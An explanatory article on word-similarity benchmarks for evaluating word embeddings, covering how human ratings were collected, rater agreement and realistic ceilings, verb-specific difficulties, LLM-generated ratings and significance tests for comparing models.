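# Agreement with human similarity judgments as a test of word representations, and its limits for verbs and colour words

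## What the test measures and how it is scored

Word similarity evaluation is a method for checking how well a computer model represents the meanings of words. People rate how similar the two words are in each pair on a fixed list. Researchers then use the model to compute a similarity score for each pair, and measure how closely the model's ordering of the pairs matches the human one. The list with its averaged ratings is called a benchmark. The match between the orderings is called rank agreement, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The method goes back to 1965, when Rubenstein and Goodenough gathered ratings for 65 pairs of nouns to test a theory about meaning and context. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016), in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, called it the most popular way of examining word representations directly.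 More recently, Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, used it to score every model they trained.

Agreement is usually lower for verbs than for concrete nouns. Colour words are a special case because a language has few of them and their score depends on which human measure researchers choose.

### Word vectors

A word vector, also called an embedding, is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word. The list typically has between 50 and 1,000 entries, and no single entry has a clear meaning. Together, the entries give the word a position in a space with one dimension per entry, where words with similar meanings tend to lie near one another.

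The theory behind this is the distributional hypothesis, which linguists formulated in the 1950s and which holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. For example, *cat* and *dog* both fit the gap in "I just took my __ to the vet" (Boleda 2026, *Distributional Semantics*). Readers can also infer a word's meaning from its contexts. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin 2025) illustrates this with *ongchoi*, a word most English speakers do not know. A reader who finds it sautéed with garlic, served over rice, and its leaves eaten with salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in the same contexts.

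Word2vec, a program from 2013, turns that guess into arithmetic. Its skip-gram method gives every word a random vector to begin with and then works through a large body of text. At the word *apricot* in "tablespoon of apricot jam", it takes *jam* as a true neighbour and draws a few random words, say *Tolstoy* and *matrix*, as false ones. Each word also has a second vector for its role as a neighbour. Write w for the vector of *apricot*, c for the neighbour vector of *jam*, and n₁ to nₖ for those of the random words. Training reduces the quantity

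L = −[ log σ(c · w) + log σ(−n₁ · w) + … + log σ(−nₖ · w) ]

The dot product c · w multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. L falls when w has a high dot product with the true neighbour and low ones with the random words. So each training step changes w to

w + η[ (1 − σ(c · w)) c − σ(n₁ · w) n₁ − … − σ(nₖ · w) nₖ ]

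where η is a small step size. The word moves a little towards *jam* and a little away from *Tolstoy*, and it moves further when the current vectors predict the neighbour badly. Nothing in the procedure compares *apricot* with *peach*. But *peach* also turns up beside *jam*, *ripe* and *tree*, so the same neighbour vectors pull on it, and the two fruits end up in the same region.

### From many vectors to one

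Word2vec learns one vector per word, which merges all of the word's uses. The noun *run* and the verb *run* share a vector, and *mouse* has one vector for both the animal and the device. Later models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, compute a new vector for a word in each sentence. Most benchmarks list words without sentences, so researchers who want to test such a model need a way to get a single vector for each word from it.

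Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, supplied the recipe, which consists of averaging twice. BERT cuts some words into pieces, *donut* into *don* and *ut* for instance, and computes a vector for each piece. The first average runs over the N pieces of the word in one sentence, and the second over the M sentences that contain it:

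word in one sentence = (s₁ + … + s_N) / N

word overall = (w₁ + … + w_M) / M

They also tried taking the smallest or largest value in each position and, for the pieces, keeping only the last one. Averaging did best at both steps. It also did much better than feeding the model the word alone, perhaps because the model rarely if ever saw a word alone in training. Using more sentences also helped. For the 24-layer version of BERT, rank agreement on SimVerb-3500, a benchmark of verb pairs, rose from 0.369 with 100,000 sentences to 0.428 with a million, spread over about 2,000 words. Each layer has its own vectors, and each figure comes from whichever layer scored highest on that benchmark, so both somewhat overstate the model's performance.

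Averaging a word's vectors across sentences loses information. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports that a single fixed vector explains, on average, less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors across sentences, in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The test therefore leaves out most of what these models compute about a word in use. Averaging the pieces of a split word is a smaller problem. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) confirmed that this is the best strategy with few exceptions, but also found that pairs containing a split word generally get higher similarity values than pairs of whole words. This can raise a pair in the model's ordering for reasons unrelated to meaning.

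### Scoring a model by hand

The usual number for a pair of words is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin calculate it for simple vectors that count how often *pie*, *data* and *computer* occur near a word in Wikipedia. *Cherry* has the counts (442, 8, 2), *digital* (5, 1683, 1670) and *information* (5, 3982, 3325). The cosine of *information* with *cherry* is 0.018, and with *digital* it is 0.996. Although *information* has about twice the counts of *digital*, their cosine is almost 1 because dividing by the lengths removes the effect of how common each word is.

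The second step compares the model's ordering of the pairs with the human one by Spearman's rho. Rank the n pairs by human rating and again by cosine similarity, let d be the difference between a pair's two ranks, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

When values are tied, the tied pairs share an average rank, and rho is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. The human ratings below come from *SimVerb-3500* (Gerz, Vulić and colleagues, 2016), which uses a scale from 0 to 10. The model scores are invented.

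| Verb pair | Human rating | Human rank | Model score (invented) | Model rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reply / respond | 9.79 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 | 1 |
| cook / bake | 7.80 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| participate / join | 5.64 | 3 | 0.40 | 5 | 4 |
| walk / crawl | 2.32 | 4 | 0.55 | 4 | 0 |
| stay / leave | 0.17 | 5 | 0.62 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences sum to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.50. Much of the disagreement comes from *stay / leave*. Raters were told to score opposites low, but people stay in and leave the same hotels, jobs and parties, so a model trained on contexts will tend to place the two verbs close together. If the invented model had ranked that pair last, *participate / join* and *walk / crawl* would each have moved up one place, the squared differences would have summed to 4, and ρ would have been 0.80. One pair can change ρ this much in a list of five but would barely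 affect it in a list of 3,500. This doesn't settle how large a gap between two models' scores must be to be meaningful.

Ranks are preferable to raw scores because a human rating of 5.64 and a cosine of 0.40 are different kinds of quantity, and there is no reason to expect a linear relationship between the two scales. Cosines from different models do not share a scale either. In *Word Representation Learning in Multimodal Pre-Trained Transformers* (2021), Pezzelle, Takmaz and Fernández found that some models give low cosines to nearly all word pairs and others give high ones, depending on how densely the word vectors are packed. A second invented model with scores of 0.95, 0.96, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 for the five pairs would seem to show that all the verbs are nearly synonymous, yet it would get the same rho of 0.50. However, rho ignores distances, so it treats the gap between *reply / respond*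 and *cook / bake* like any other gap of one place.

### Similarity and relatedness

Two words are similar if they name the same kind of thing, like *cup* and *mug*. They are related if they name things that people encounter together, like *coffee* and *cup*, even if the things themselves are quite different. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) built the *SimLex-999* benchmark around this distinction because older benchmarks had blurred it. In WordSim-353, the most widely used benchmark at the time, *coffee / cup* scores 6.8, higher than *car / train*, although a car and a train share a function, wheels and windows. *Clothes / closet* scores 8.00 in WordSim-353 and 1.96 in SimLex-999.

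Similarity and relatedness overlap. Hill and colleagues took word pairs from a database of free associations, in which people write down the first word that a given word brings to mind, and compared the strength of each association with the pair's similarity in WordNet, a hand-built network of word meanings. The rank correlation was 0.65. But more than a tenth of the associated pairs, including *refrigerator* and *food*, had a similarity below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that has learned only which words are associated will fail on these pairs.

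Training choices can push a model toward similarity or relatedness. One such choice is the window, the number of words on each side that count as neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin describe skip-gram vectors trained with two window sizes. With two words on each side, the closest words to *Hogwarts* were other fictional schools. With five, they were *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy*. Hill and colleagues found no evidence on SimLex-999 that narrow windows help with similarity. Xue and colleagues, who held the text and all other settings fixed, did find this effect. With vectors of 100 numbers, rank agreement on SimVerb-3500 was 0.270 for a window of one word and 0.229 for a window of five. On MEN, where related pairs also get high ratings, the wider window scored slightly higher, 0.740 against 0.727.

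The instructions to raters therefore affect a model's score. Raters for WordSim-353 were told to treat opposites as similar. If raters following that rule had ranked *stay / leave* third among the five verb pairs, moving *participate / join* and *walk / crawl* down one place each, the invented model above would have scored 0.80 instead of 0.50 without any change to the model.

### Choosing between two words

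Another way to collect judgments is to ask which of two words, A or B, is closer in meaning to a third word, C. In *The Three Terms Task*, Borghesani, Armoza and colleagues (2023) asked 1,322 people questions of this form, such as whether *lemon* is closer to *squeezer* or to *sour*, and obtained at least 17 answers for each of 2,555 triplets. They object to rating pairs partly because one person's 6 may be another's 8, and a person's own standard can drift over a long questionnaire. Choosing between two words requires no scale. The other option also sets the context for the comparison. For example, *cup* is the right match for *coffee* when the other option is *plate*, but not when it is *bean*.

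The model's choice is whichever of A and B has the higher cosine similarity to C. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, score a model by the share of triplets on which this choice matches the human majority. Guessing gives about 0.5 on this measure, whereas an unrelated ordering gives a rho of 0, so the two kinds of score are not on the same scale. The average human rater agrees with the majority 82% of the time.

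The Three Terms Task does not distinguish similarity from relatedness, so people may judge closeness by either. The title of Linhardt and colleagues' paper comes from a triplet where the difference matters. Asked whether *cat* is closer to *rat* or *meow*, most people chose *meow*, while the vectors of every model that had only its basic training put *rat* nearer. This counts as an error in the Three Terms Task, but *rat* would be the correct answer under the SimLex-999 guidelines, since a cat and a rat are both small mammals and a meow is a noise.

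In a variant of the question, people see three items and pick the odd one out, which marks the other two as the most similar pair. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) uses 4.7 million such judgments about 1,854 objects, collected from 12,340 people. These cover less than half a percent of the more than one billion possible triplets, so researchers fit vectors to the answers and use them to calculate the similarity of any pair. Researchers can apply the same test to a language model's vectors. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) calculates the three pairwise similarities in each triplet and picks the item outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. It also scores the same representations on SimLex-999 by Spearman's rho.

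Triplets also let a researcher pick only the questions on which two sets of vectors disagree, so that every question helps to distinguish them. *AI‐Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts* does this. The resulting percentages are a poor estimate of how either set would do on randomly chosen triplets.

### Arrangement and use

Rank agreement and triplet accuracy both measure how well the distances between words in the model's representations match human judgments of which words are more alike. A high score means that the model's ordering resembles people's, however the model arrived at it.

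The score does not show what produced the agreement with human judgments. When Gerz and colleagues published SimVerb-3500, the best model trained on text alone reached 0.36. The best overall reached 0.63, but it owed a good deal to knowledge that people had already organised, because its developers had tuned its vectors on a database of paraphrases and then adjusted them with further linguistic constraints. Word frequency can also affect the score. Faruqui and colleagues cite a finding that words of similar frequency tend to lie closer together than their meanings warrant. According to that finding, if the vocabulary is ranked from most to least common, the average rank of a word's thousand nearest neighbours is about 1000 × r^0.17, where r is the word's own rank. That gives roughly 2,200 for the 100th most common word and roughly 4,800 for the 10,000th. Dividing by vector length corrects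 for frequency in the raw counts but does not remove this effect.

A good arrangement of vectors also does not mean that the model uses it. Linhardt and colleagues tested this by scoring models on the Three Terms Task both from their vectors and by asking them the question in words. Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, matched the human majority on 80% of triplets by its vectors but on only 44% by its answers, which is no better than guessing. Only 4% of its answers were unusable, so formatting failures explain little of the gap. The vector figure comes from the best-scoring layer, which somewhat exaggerates the gap. In the version with seven billion parameters, both figures were 79%. Among the models they tested, size had little effect on how well the vectors agreed with people but a large effect on how well the answers did.

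## How the human ratings were collected and how far people agree

Every rank agreement score compares a model with an average of human ratings, which depends on who the raters were, which pairs they saw and what question they answered. The five benchmarks Pezzelle and colleagues used to test their models differ in all three.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Parts of speech | What raters judged | Raters per pair | Mean concreteness (1 to 5) |
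|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG-65 | 65 | nouns | similarity of meaning | 15 | 4.37 |
| WordSim-353 | 353 | nouns, verbs, adjectives | mostly relatedness; opposites count as similar | 13 or 16 | 3.82 |
| MEN | 3,000 | nouns, verbs, adjectives | relatedness | 50 comparisons with other pairs | 4.41 |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | 666 noun, 222 verb and 111 adjective pairs | similarity | about 50, at least 36 after exclusions | 3.61 |
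| SimVerb-3500 | 3,500 | verbs | similarity; opposites low | at least 10 | 3.08 |

Pezzelle and colleagues calculated the concreteness figures by looking up each word in a large set of human ratings, averaging the two words of each pair and then averaging over the pairs. MEN has the highest concreteness because its builders chose words that occur as labels in a collection of images. They had people compare each pair with 50 others instead of giving it a numerical rating, and the pair's score is the number of times people chose it as the more related.

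MEN and SimVerb-3500 are therefore a poor basis for comparing nouns with verbs. If a model does well on MEN and badly on SimVerb-3500, the cause may be the word class, the abstractness of the words, or the fact that people rated relatedness for MEN and similarity for SimVerb-3500.

### The question put to raters

Raters for WordSim-353 scored word pairs from 0 for "totally unrelated" to 10 for "very closely related", although the result was called a similarity score. For SimLex-999, Hill and colleagues wanted ratings of similarity alone. They thought a definition of similarity would need separate cases for different kinds of words, so they taught raters by example instead. Their instructions begin with synonyms such as *cup / mug*, continue with near-synonyms such as *alligator / crocodile*, and then give *car / tyre* and *car / crash* as examples of words that are related but name different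 types of thing. Raters who felt unsure were told to think back to the synonyms and go by their intuition as native speakers.

To find out how much the instructions affected the ratings, Hill and colleagues had another 100 people rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex-999 instructions. The average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. The rank correlation between the old and new ratings was 0.76, so a model that reproduced the original ratings perfectly would score only 0.76 against the new ones. The correlation was just 0.38 for the pairs that earlier researchers had classified as associated but not similar.

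The scores of individual pairs also depend on the question raters were asked. According to the SimLex-999 page of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory, *clothes / closet* scores about six points lower in SimLex-999 than in WordSim-353, while *coast / shore* scores 9.00 and 9.10 respectively, because synonyms score high under either question.

Even the stricter SimLex-999 guidelines do not cover opposites or two members of one category, such as *knife* and *fork*. Raters placed opposites low anyway, at 1.72 on average against 7.70 for synonyms. A rater can call *knife* and *fork* similar because both are cutlery, or dissimilar because their differences stand out within that category, and Hill and colleagues accept that this is a matter of perspective.

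### How SimVerb-3500 was made

SimLex-999 has only 222 verb pairs, and it has no verbs from 39 of the 101 top-level classes in VerbNet, a lexicon that groups verbs by shared meaning and grammar. Gerz and colleagues built SimVerb-3500 to fill this gap. They started from the same free-association database that Hill and colleagues had used and took every pair of verbs in which more than two people had produced the second verb in response to the first. They removed pairs with multi-word verbs (*quit / give up*), inflected forms and auxiliaries, which left 3,072 pairs.

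That list had fewer than three verbs from each of 33 VerbNet classes. Gerz and colleagues drew more verbs from those classes and paired them with one another, which added 81 pairs. The last 347 pairs are random recombinations of verbs already on the list, excluding any found in the association database. They cover the bottom of the similarity scale, with pairs such as *snooze / happen*, which raters scored 0. The full set has 827 verbs, 677 of which are in the most frequent quarter of verbs in the British National Corpus.

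Gerz and colleagues recruited 843 native English speakers aged 18 to 50, mostly from Britain and the United States, on the platform Prolific Academic. Each person rated one of 70 lists covering the 3,500 pairs. A list had 79 items: 50 pairs unique to that list, 20 that appeared on every list, and 9 repeats to catch people who gave the same pair different ratings. Raters moved a slider from 0 to 6, and Gerz and colleagues later rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 10. The guidelines were those of SimLex-999, plus an explicit instruction to give opposites low ratings.

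Raters answered three check questions by choosing the most similar of three pairs, for example *run / jog*, *run / walk* and *jog / sweat*. One wrong answer ended the survey and cancelled that person's ratings. Three quarters of the excluded raters failed a check question. The others rated the repeats inconsistently or answered in a pattern, such as alternating between two values. Gerz and colleagues accepted 84% of raters, which left about ten for each pair.

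Hill and colleagues recruited 500 raters. Of these, 32 rated consistently higher or lower than everyone else, and the researchers shifted their ratings by one point. They then excluded 99 people. Six had failed a check question, and the others either agreed poorly with the rest or were among those whose removal most raised the overall agreement. This filtering removes careless raters, but it can also remove careful people with unusual judgments, and it raises the agreement figure either way.

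### Two measures of agreement

Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-SimLex*, a benchmark that covers twelve languages, give the formulas for the two usual measures of rater agreement. Let sᵢ be the ratings of person i, N the number of people, and μᵢ the average rating of everyone except person i. Then

between single raters = 2 Σ ρ(sᵢ, sⱼ) / (N(N − 1)), summed over all pairs of people

one rater against the rest = Σ ρ(sᵢ, μᵢ) / N

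The second figure is normally higher, because the average of many people is steadier than any one of them.

| Benchmark | Between single raters | One rater against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| SimVerb-3500 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Multi-SimLex, English part | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Hill and colleagues cite an agreement of 0.85 for RG-65, measured as an ordinary correlation. Agreement cannot be calculated in the usual way for MEN because of its design. Two of its creators independently rated the whole set, with an agreement of 0.68, and ordinary raters would probably have agreed less.

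These agreement figures are hard to compare across benchmarks because each team handled disagreement differently. Pilehvar and colleagues (2018) report agreement of about 0.90 for *Card-660*, a benchmark of rare words, against an estimated 0.41 for an older rare-word set. But they measured the 0.90 after asking raters to reconsider the ratings that were furthest from everyone else's.

Comparing parts of speech within one benchmark is fairer. In SimLex-999, single raters agreed at 0.79 on adjectives, 0.72 on verbs and 0.61 on nouns, and they agreed more on abstract pairs than on concrete ones. Hill and colleagues suggest that adjectives are easy because many lie along a single scale, such as *freezing*, *cold*, *warm* and *hot*. In *Multi-SimLex*, agreement between single raters was also highest for adjectives in all twelve languages, and it was higher for verbs than for nouns in eight of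 them. So disagreement among raters does not explain why models score low on verbs.

The 0.84 for SimVerb-3500 is harder to explain. It is well above the 0.72 for verbs in SimLex-999 and the 0.71 for English verbs in *Multi-SimLex*, although all three teams used much the same guidelines. Stricter checks raise the correlation, and so does a list with more pairs at the two ends of the scale, even if the raters are equally careful. Gerz and colleagues do not separate these causes.

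### Why 0.67 is not an upper limit

Language technology researchers commonly treated the agreement between human raters as the best score a model could be expected to reach. On WordSim-353, the agreement between single raters was 0.61 and a 2012 model reached 0.71, which by that standard would have meant that the problem was solved. Yet, as Hill and colleagues point out, no model could then produce a dictionary or thesaurus that people would trust as much as a handmade one.

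The comparison is unfair to people. When two raters are compared, the quirks of both lower the correlation. When a model is compared with the benchmark, the other side is an average in which most of the quirks have cancelled out. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a value that all raters share and a deviation that belongs to the individual. Scale the ratings so that their total variance is 1. If two raters correlate at r = 0.67, the shared part accounts for 0.67 of the variance and the individual part for 0.33. Averaging k raters leaves the shared part as it is and divides the individual part by k. The share of variance in the average that is common to all raters, which statisticians call its reliability, is then

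R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. For 50 raters it gives 33.5 / 33.83 = 0.99, and the rounded result is the same for 36, the smallest number left for any SimLex-999 pair. The average from a second group of 50 similar people would correlate with the first at about 0.99. The limit for a model is the square root of R, about 0.995, because a model's scores, unlike a second group's average, need not include variation from individual raters' quirks.

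By the same reasoning, one person's ratings correlate with the shared values at √0.67 = 0.82, and the average of two people's ratings at 0.90. A model that scored 0.85 on SimLex-999 would therefore be closer to the consensus than a typical person but further from it than the average of two typical people. This would not make it better than people at judging meaning, because the consensus is made up only of people's judgments, and someone who rates *knife / fork* lower than most others do has not made a mistake.

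The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Raters deviate independently of one another. If most of them misread the instructions in the same way, averaging preserves the error.
- Raters are interchangeable, with the same shared values and equally large deviations. Two camps with different ideas of similarity would break this.
- The figure for r describes ordinary correlations among the people who were recruited. The published figures are rank correlations among those who survived the exclusions.

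The last of these matters little for the conclusion, because even if the true agreement among all the recruits were 0.50, the average of 50 raters would have a reliability of 0.98. The other two matter more, and the benchmarks can be used to check them. From the agreement between single raters, the formula predicts that one rater's scores will correlate with the average of the others at 0.81 in SimLex-999 and 0.91 in SimVerb-3500. The published figures are 0.78 and 0.86, so real raters are somewhat less uniform than the formula assumes.

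The 170 verb pairs that appear in both benchmarks provide a stronger check. Different people rated them on different platforms, and the formula predicts that the two sets of averages should correlate at about 0.98. Gerz and colleagues found 0.91. They reasonably take this as proof that the two sets are consistent, but it is also the best available estimate of how well a new group of people would do if scored the way a model is. For verbs, a realistic ceiling is probably nearer 0.9 than 0.99. Both figures are far above the 0.67 or 0.72 that comparing single raters would suggest.

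### What an average leaves out

If five people rate a pair 0 and five rate it 6, the average is 3, the same as if all ten had chosen 3. Average ratings in the middle of the scale often reflect this kind of disagreement. Vulić and colleagues looked for unanimous pairs in English, Spanish, Kiswahili and Welsh. They found many with a rating of 4 or more, but none where everyone chose 1 or 2, everyone chose 2 or 3, or everyone chose 3 or 4.

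In SimVerb-3500, the standard deviation of the ratings for a pair averaged 0.86 for opposites, 0.92 for unrelated verbs, 1.34 for synonyms and about 1.4 for the remaining relations. With ten raters, a standard deviation of 1.4 gives the average rating a standard error of about 0.44 (1.4 / √10). The human order of two neighbouring pairs in the middle of the scale is therefore close to arbitrary, but a model that orders them differently still scores lower on rank agreement.

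The averages also do not show which sense of a word the raters had in mind. Hill and colleagues gave no sentences as context, partly because choosing a list of senses for each word would have been subjective, and partly because the other word in the pair usually makes the sense clear. They also left out words that switch too freely between parts of speech. This approach seems to have worked for verbs, since Gerz and colleagues found the same spread of ratings, about 1.3, for verbs with few senses in WordNet as for verbs with many. However, a small spread only shows that raters settled on the same sense. A model with one vector per word cannot choose a sense, because its vector mixes all of them.

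Triplet data can preserve some of this information. For each question in the Three Terms Task, Linhardt and colleagues calculate an agreement score by dividing the difference between the votes for the two options by the total number of votes. A vote of 12 to 5 gives 0.41, and a vote of 17 to 0 gives 1. Their main accuracy figure uses only the majority answer, so a narrow vote counts as much as a unanimous one.

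### The same pairs in twelve languages

The *Multi-SimLex* project tested whether ratings depend on the rater's language. Vulić and colleagues assembled 1,888 English pairs, 469 of them verbs, mostly from existing benchmarks including SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500. Translators put them into eleven other languages, including Mandarin, Russian, Welsh and Kiswahili. For a sample of the pairs, independent translators chose the same words 85% of the time.

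In each language, at least ten native speakers rated every pair from 0 to 6. They then reconsidered any rating 1.5 points or more from the average of the others, without seeing the others' ratings. Finally, the researchers dropped the raters who agreed least with the rest. Agreement between individual raters ranged from 0.53 in Russian to 0.73 in Yue Chinese.

The rank correlations between languages range from 0.63 (Mandarin and Kiswahili) to 0.86 (Mandarin and Yue Chinese). English correlates with the others at between 0.66 and 0.83. These correlations are high for translated lists, but all are lower than the 0.91 between two groups of English speakers. English has a slight advantage in this comparison because every other list was translated from it, and two translations can depart from the English in different ways.

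Many of the gaps between languages have ordinary explanations. English speakers rated *bank / seat* 0, and Spanish speakers rated *banco / asiento* 5.1, because *banco* also means a bench. *Sunset / evening* scored 1.6 in English and 5.5 in Kiswahili, where the word for sunset can also mean the evening. Welsh raters all gave 0 to the translation of *promise / swear*, possibly because they did not know or use the translator's word for *swear*. The pair scored 4.3 or more in the other three languages compared.

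Speakers of languages from nearby places gave more similar ratings (the correlation between geographic distance and difference in ratings was 0.65). Vulić and colleagues found an equally strong link between ratings and grammar, but they suspect that geography explains both. SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500 therefore compare models with English speakers, and a model trained on many languages may score lower because it has correctly learned similarities that hold in another language.

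### Ratings from language models

Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, estimates that collecting ten ratings for each of 40,000 words would cost at least $4,000, even at the US federal minimum wage. He therefore gave GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, the human raters' instructions and presented each word pair separately. Its ratings had a rank agreement of 0.86 with the human ratings in SimLex-999 and 0.81 with those in SimVerb-3500.

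GPT-4 agreed with the average human rating more closely than a typical rater agreed with the rest on SimLex-999 (0.86 against 0.78), but less closely on SimVerb-3500 (0.81 against 0.86). GPT-4's scores come from asking it for a similarity rating, so they are not comparable with scores from word vectors and cosine similarity. Both benchmarks had also been online for years, so the model may have seen the ratings in its training text, which could have raised its scores.

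Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, consider this a chief concern with any model whose training data are secret, because it makes the model's abilities very hard to evaluate. They recommend checking a model's ratings against human ones before using them, and asking about each item in a fresh query, since earlier questions and answers affect later ones. They tested a different property, how familiar English words are. Existing models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings, which rose to 0.9 after further training on the task.

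Researchers can also validate such ratings by testing whether they predict something other than ratings. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) did this for metaphors in English and Italian. Familiarity ratings from three GPT models predicted people's response times and the size of their brain responses about as well as human ratings did, provided that researchers queried the models through the programming interface and not the chat website. Copied ratings are a less likely explanation for this result, but it may not carry over to verb similarity, which is very different from metaphor familiarity.

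Even accurate machine ratings can't fully replace a panel of people, because a single number per pair doesn't show how far people disagree. *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* extends Trott's approach to this question by testing models against the variability of human word ratings as well as the average. Benchmarks built on machine ratings are also circular, since a high score against GPT-4's ratings shows only that a model agrees with GPT-4.

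## When a difference between two models means something

In Xue and colleagues' comparison of window sizes, the narrow window led by 0.041 on SimVerb-3500 and the wide one by only 0.013 on MEN. Another list of pairs, chosen in the same way, would have given somewhat different scores, so a small gap may reflect only the pairs on this particular list. Significance tests account for this kind of chance, but they don't account for gaps caused by how researchers choose layers, handle missing words or compute the cosine.

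### Tests for two models on the same pairs

Statisticians call the scores of two models on one benchmark dependent correlations, because both involve the same human ratings. This dependence makes a difference between the models easier to detect, since errors they share largely cancel. For example, text-only models tend to rate *stay / leave* as too similar, which lowers both scores. A test of the difference therefore needs each model's rank agreement with people, r₁ and r₂, and the correlation between the two models' own similarity scores, r₁₂.

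Williams published the standard formula in 1959. With n pairs, and r̄ for the average of r₁ and r₂,

t = (r₁ − r₂) √[ (n − 3)(1 + r₁₂) / (2R + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³(n − 3)/(n − 1)) ]

R = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

If the two models were equally good, t would fall outside about ±1.96 only 5% of the time. Suppose the models score 0.52 and 0.49 and correlate at 0.80 with each other. Then R = 1 − 0.2704 − 0.2401 − 0.6400 + 0.4077 = 0.2572. For the 999 pairs of SimLex-999, the top of the fraction is 996 × 1.8 = 1,792.8 and the bottom is 0.5164. The square root is 58.9, so t = 0.03 × 58.9 = 1.77, just below the threshold for significance.

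The same gap of 0.03 gives very different results on other lists and for other pairs of models:

| Correlation between the models | 222 pairs (SimLex-999 verbs) | 999 pairs (SimLex-999) | 3,500 pairs (SimVerb-3500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.77 | 3.31 |
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 3.51 | 6.57 |

If two models correlate with each other at 0.80, the gap between their scores must be about 0.07 to be significant on the SimLex-999 verbs, 0.033 on all of SimLex-999 and 0.018 on SimVerb-3500. The verb part of SimLex-999 is therefore too small to separate most competing models. A test that treated the two scores as independent would give a test statistic of only 0.90 on SimLex-999 and 1.68 on SimVerb-3500, and would miss a difference that a test accounting for the correlation between the models detects easily.

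Published papers seldom report r₁₂, the correlation between the two models' cosines, so readers usually have to try a range of values. For Xue and colleagues' windows, t on SimVerb-3500 is about 4.0 if r₁₂ is 0.8 and 2.5 if it is 0.5, so the difference holds at either correlation. On MEN, t is 2.4 if r₁₂ is 0.9 but 1.8 if it is 0.8, so the wide window's advantage there is uncertain.

In *Multiview LSA*, Rastogi, Van Durme and Arora (2015) calculated the smallest significant gap between two models' scores on each benchmark. For two models that correlate at 0.9 with each other, the threshold is 0.013 on MEN, 0.023 on SimLex-999, 0.039 on WordSim-353 and 0.092 on RG-65. They point out that the differences an earlier paper reported on WordSim-353 could not have been significant. Their values match a one-sided test of two scores near zero. The threshold falls as scores rise, to about 0.020 on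 SimLex-999 for scores around 0.5, so their list is a rough guide.

The Williams test has at least nine alternatives. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, simulated ten tests with up to 500,000 random samples for each setting. Five had error rates too far from the intended 5%. The other five, including the Williams test and Steiger's 1980 test, had nearly the same power, and the Williams test was the most accurate in small samples. Steiger's test first applies Fisher's transformation, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), to the correlations, and it also gives 1.77 for the example on SimLex-999. The free software described in *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) runs all ten tests and has a web page for people who do not program. One of the ten gives a confidence interval for the gap instead of a significance result. In the example,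 this interval runs from −0.003 to 0.064 on SimLex-999 and from 0.012 to 0.048 on SimVerb-3500.

### Where the formula is only approximate

Williams derived the test for ordinary (Pearson) correlations of normally distributed data. Rank agreement is a Pearson correlation of ranks, which are evenly spread when there are no ties. In García-Pérez's simulations with evenly spread data, the test gave somewhat more false positives than it should, and the excess grew as the two correlations moved away from zero. The excess was small compared with that from heavily skewed data. Allowing for it, a t of 3.3 is still clearly significant, but a t of 2.0 may not be.

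A bootstrap can test the difference between two models' agreement with human similarity ratings. The researcher draws 3,500 pairs at random from the benchmark's 3,500, putting each one back after drawing it, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. The researcher then measures each model's rank agreement with the human ratings on this sample and records the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the gap is unlikely to come from the choice of pairs.

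Both methods assume that the pairs are independent, but the pairs in these benchmarks are not. SimVerb-3500 builds its 3,500 pairs from 827 verbs, so each verb appears in eight or nine pairs on average. A model with a poor vector for one verb will misplace most of the pairs containing it. The benchmark therefore holds less information than 3,500 independent pairs would, and t comes out too large. One remedy is to resample verbs instead of pairs and weight each pair by the product of its two verbs' counts in the resample.

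Even a perfect significance test over word pairs accounts only for the choice of pairs. Scores also vary between training runs of the same program that start from different random vectors. To claim that one training method beats another, a researcher has to repeat the training several times and show that the gap between methods exceeds the gap between runs.

### A test that left out the human ratings

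Shahmohammadi, Heitmeier and colleagues (2022) adjusted text-only vectors with information from images and marked most of their improvements as significant. They ran a t-test on the two models' predictions and linked to the documentation of a function for independent samples. That function compares the two models' average cosines. It doesn't use the human ratings, so the result doesn't show which model agrees better with people.

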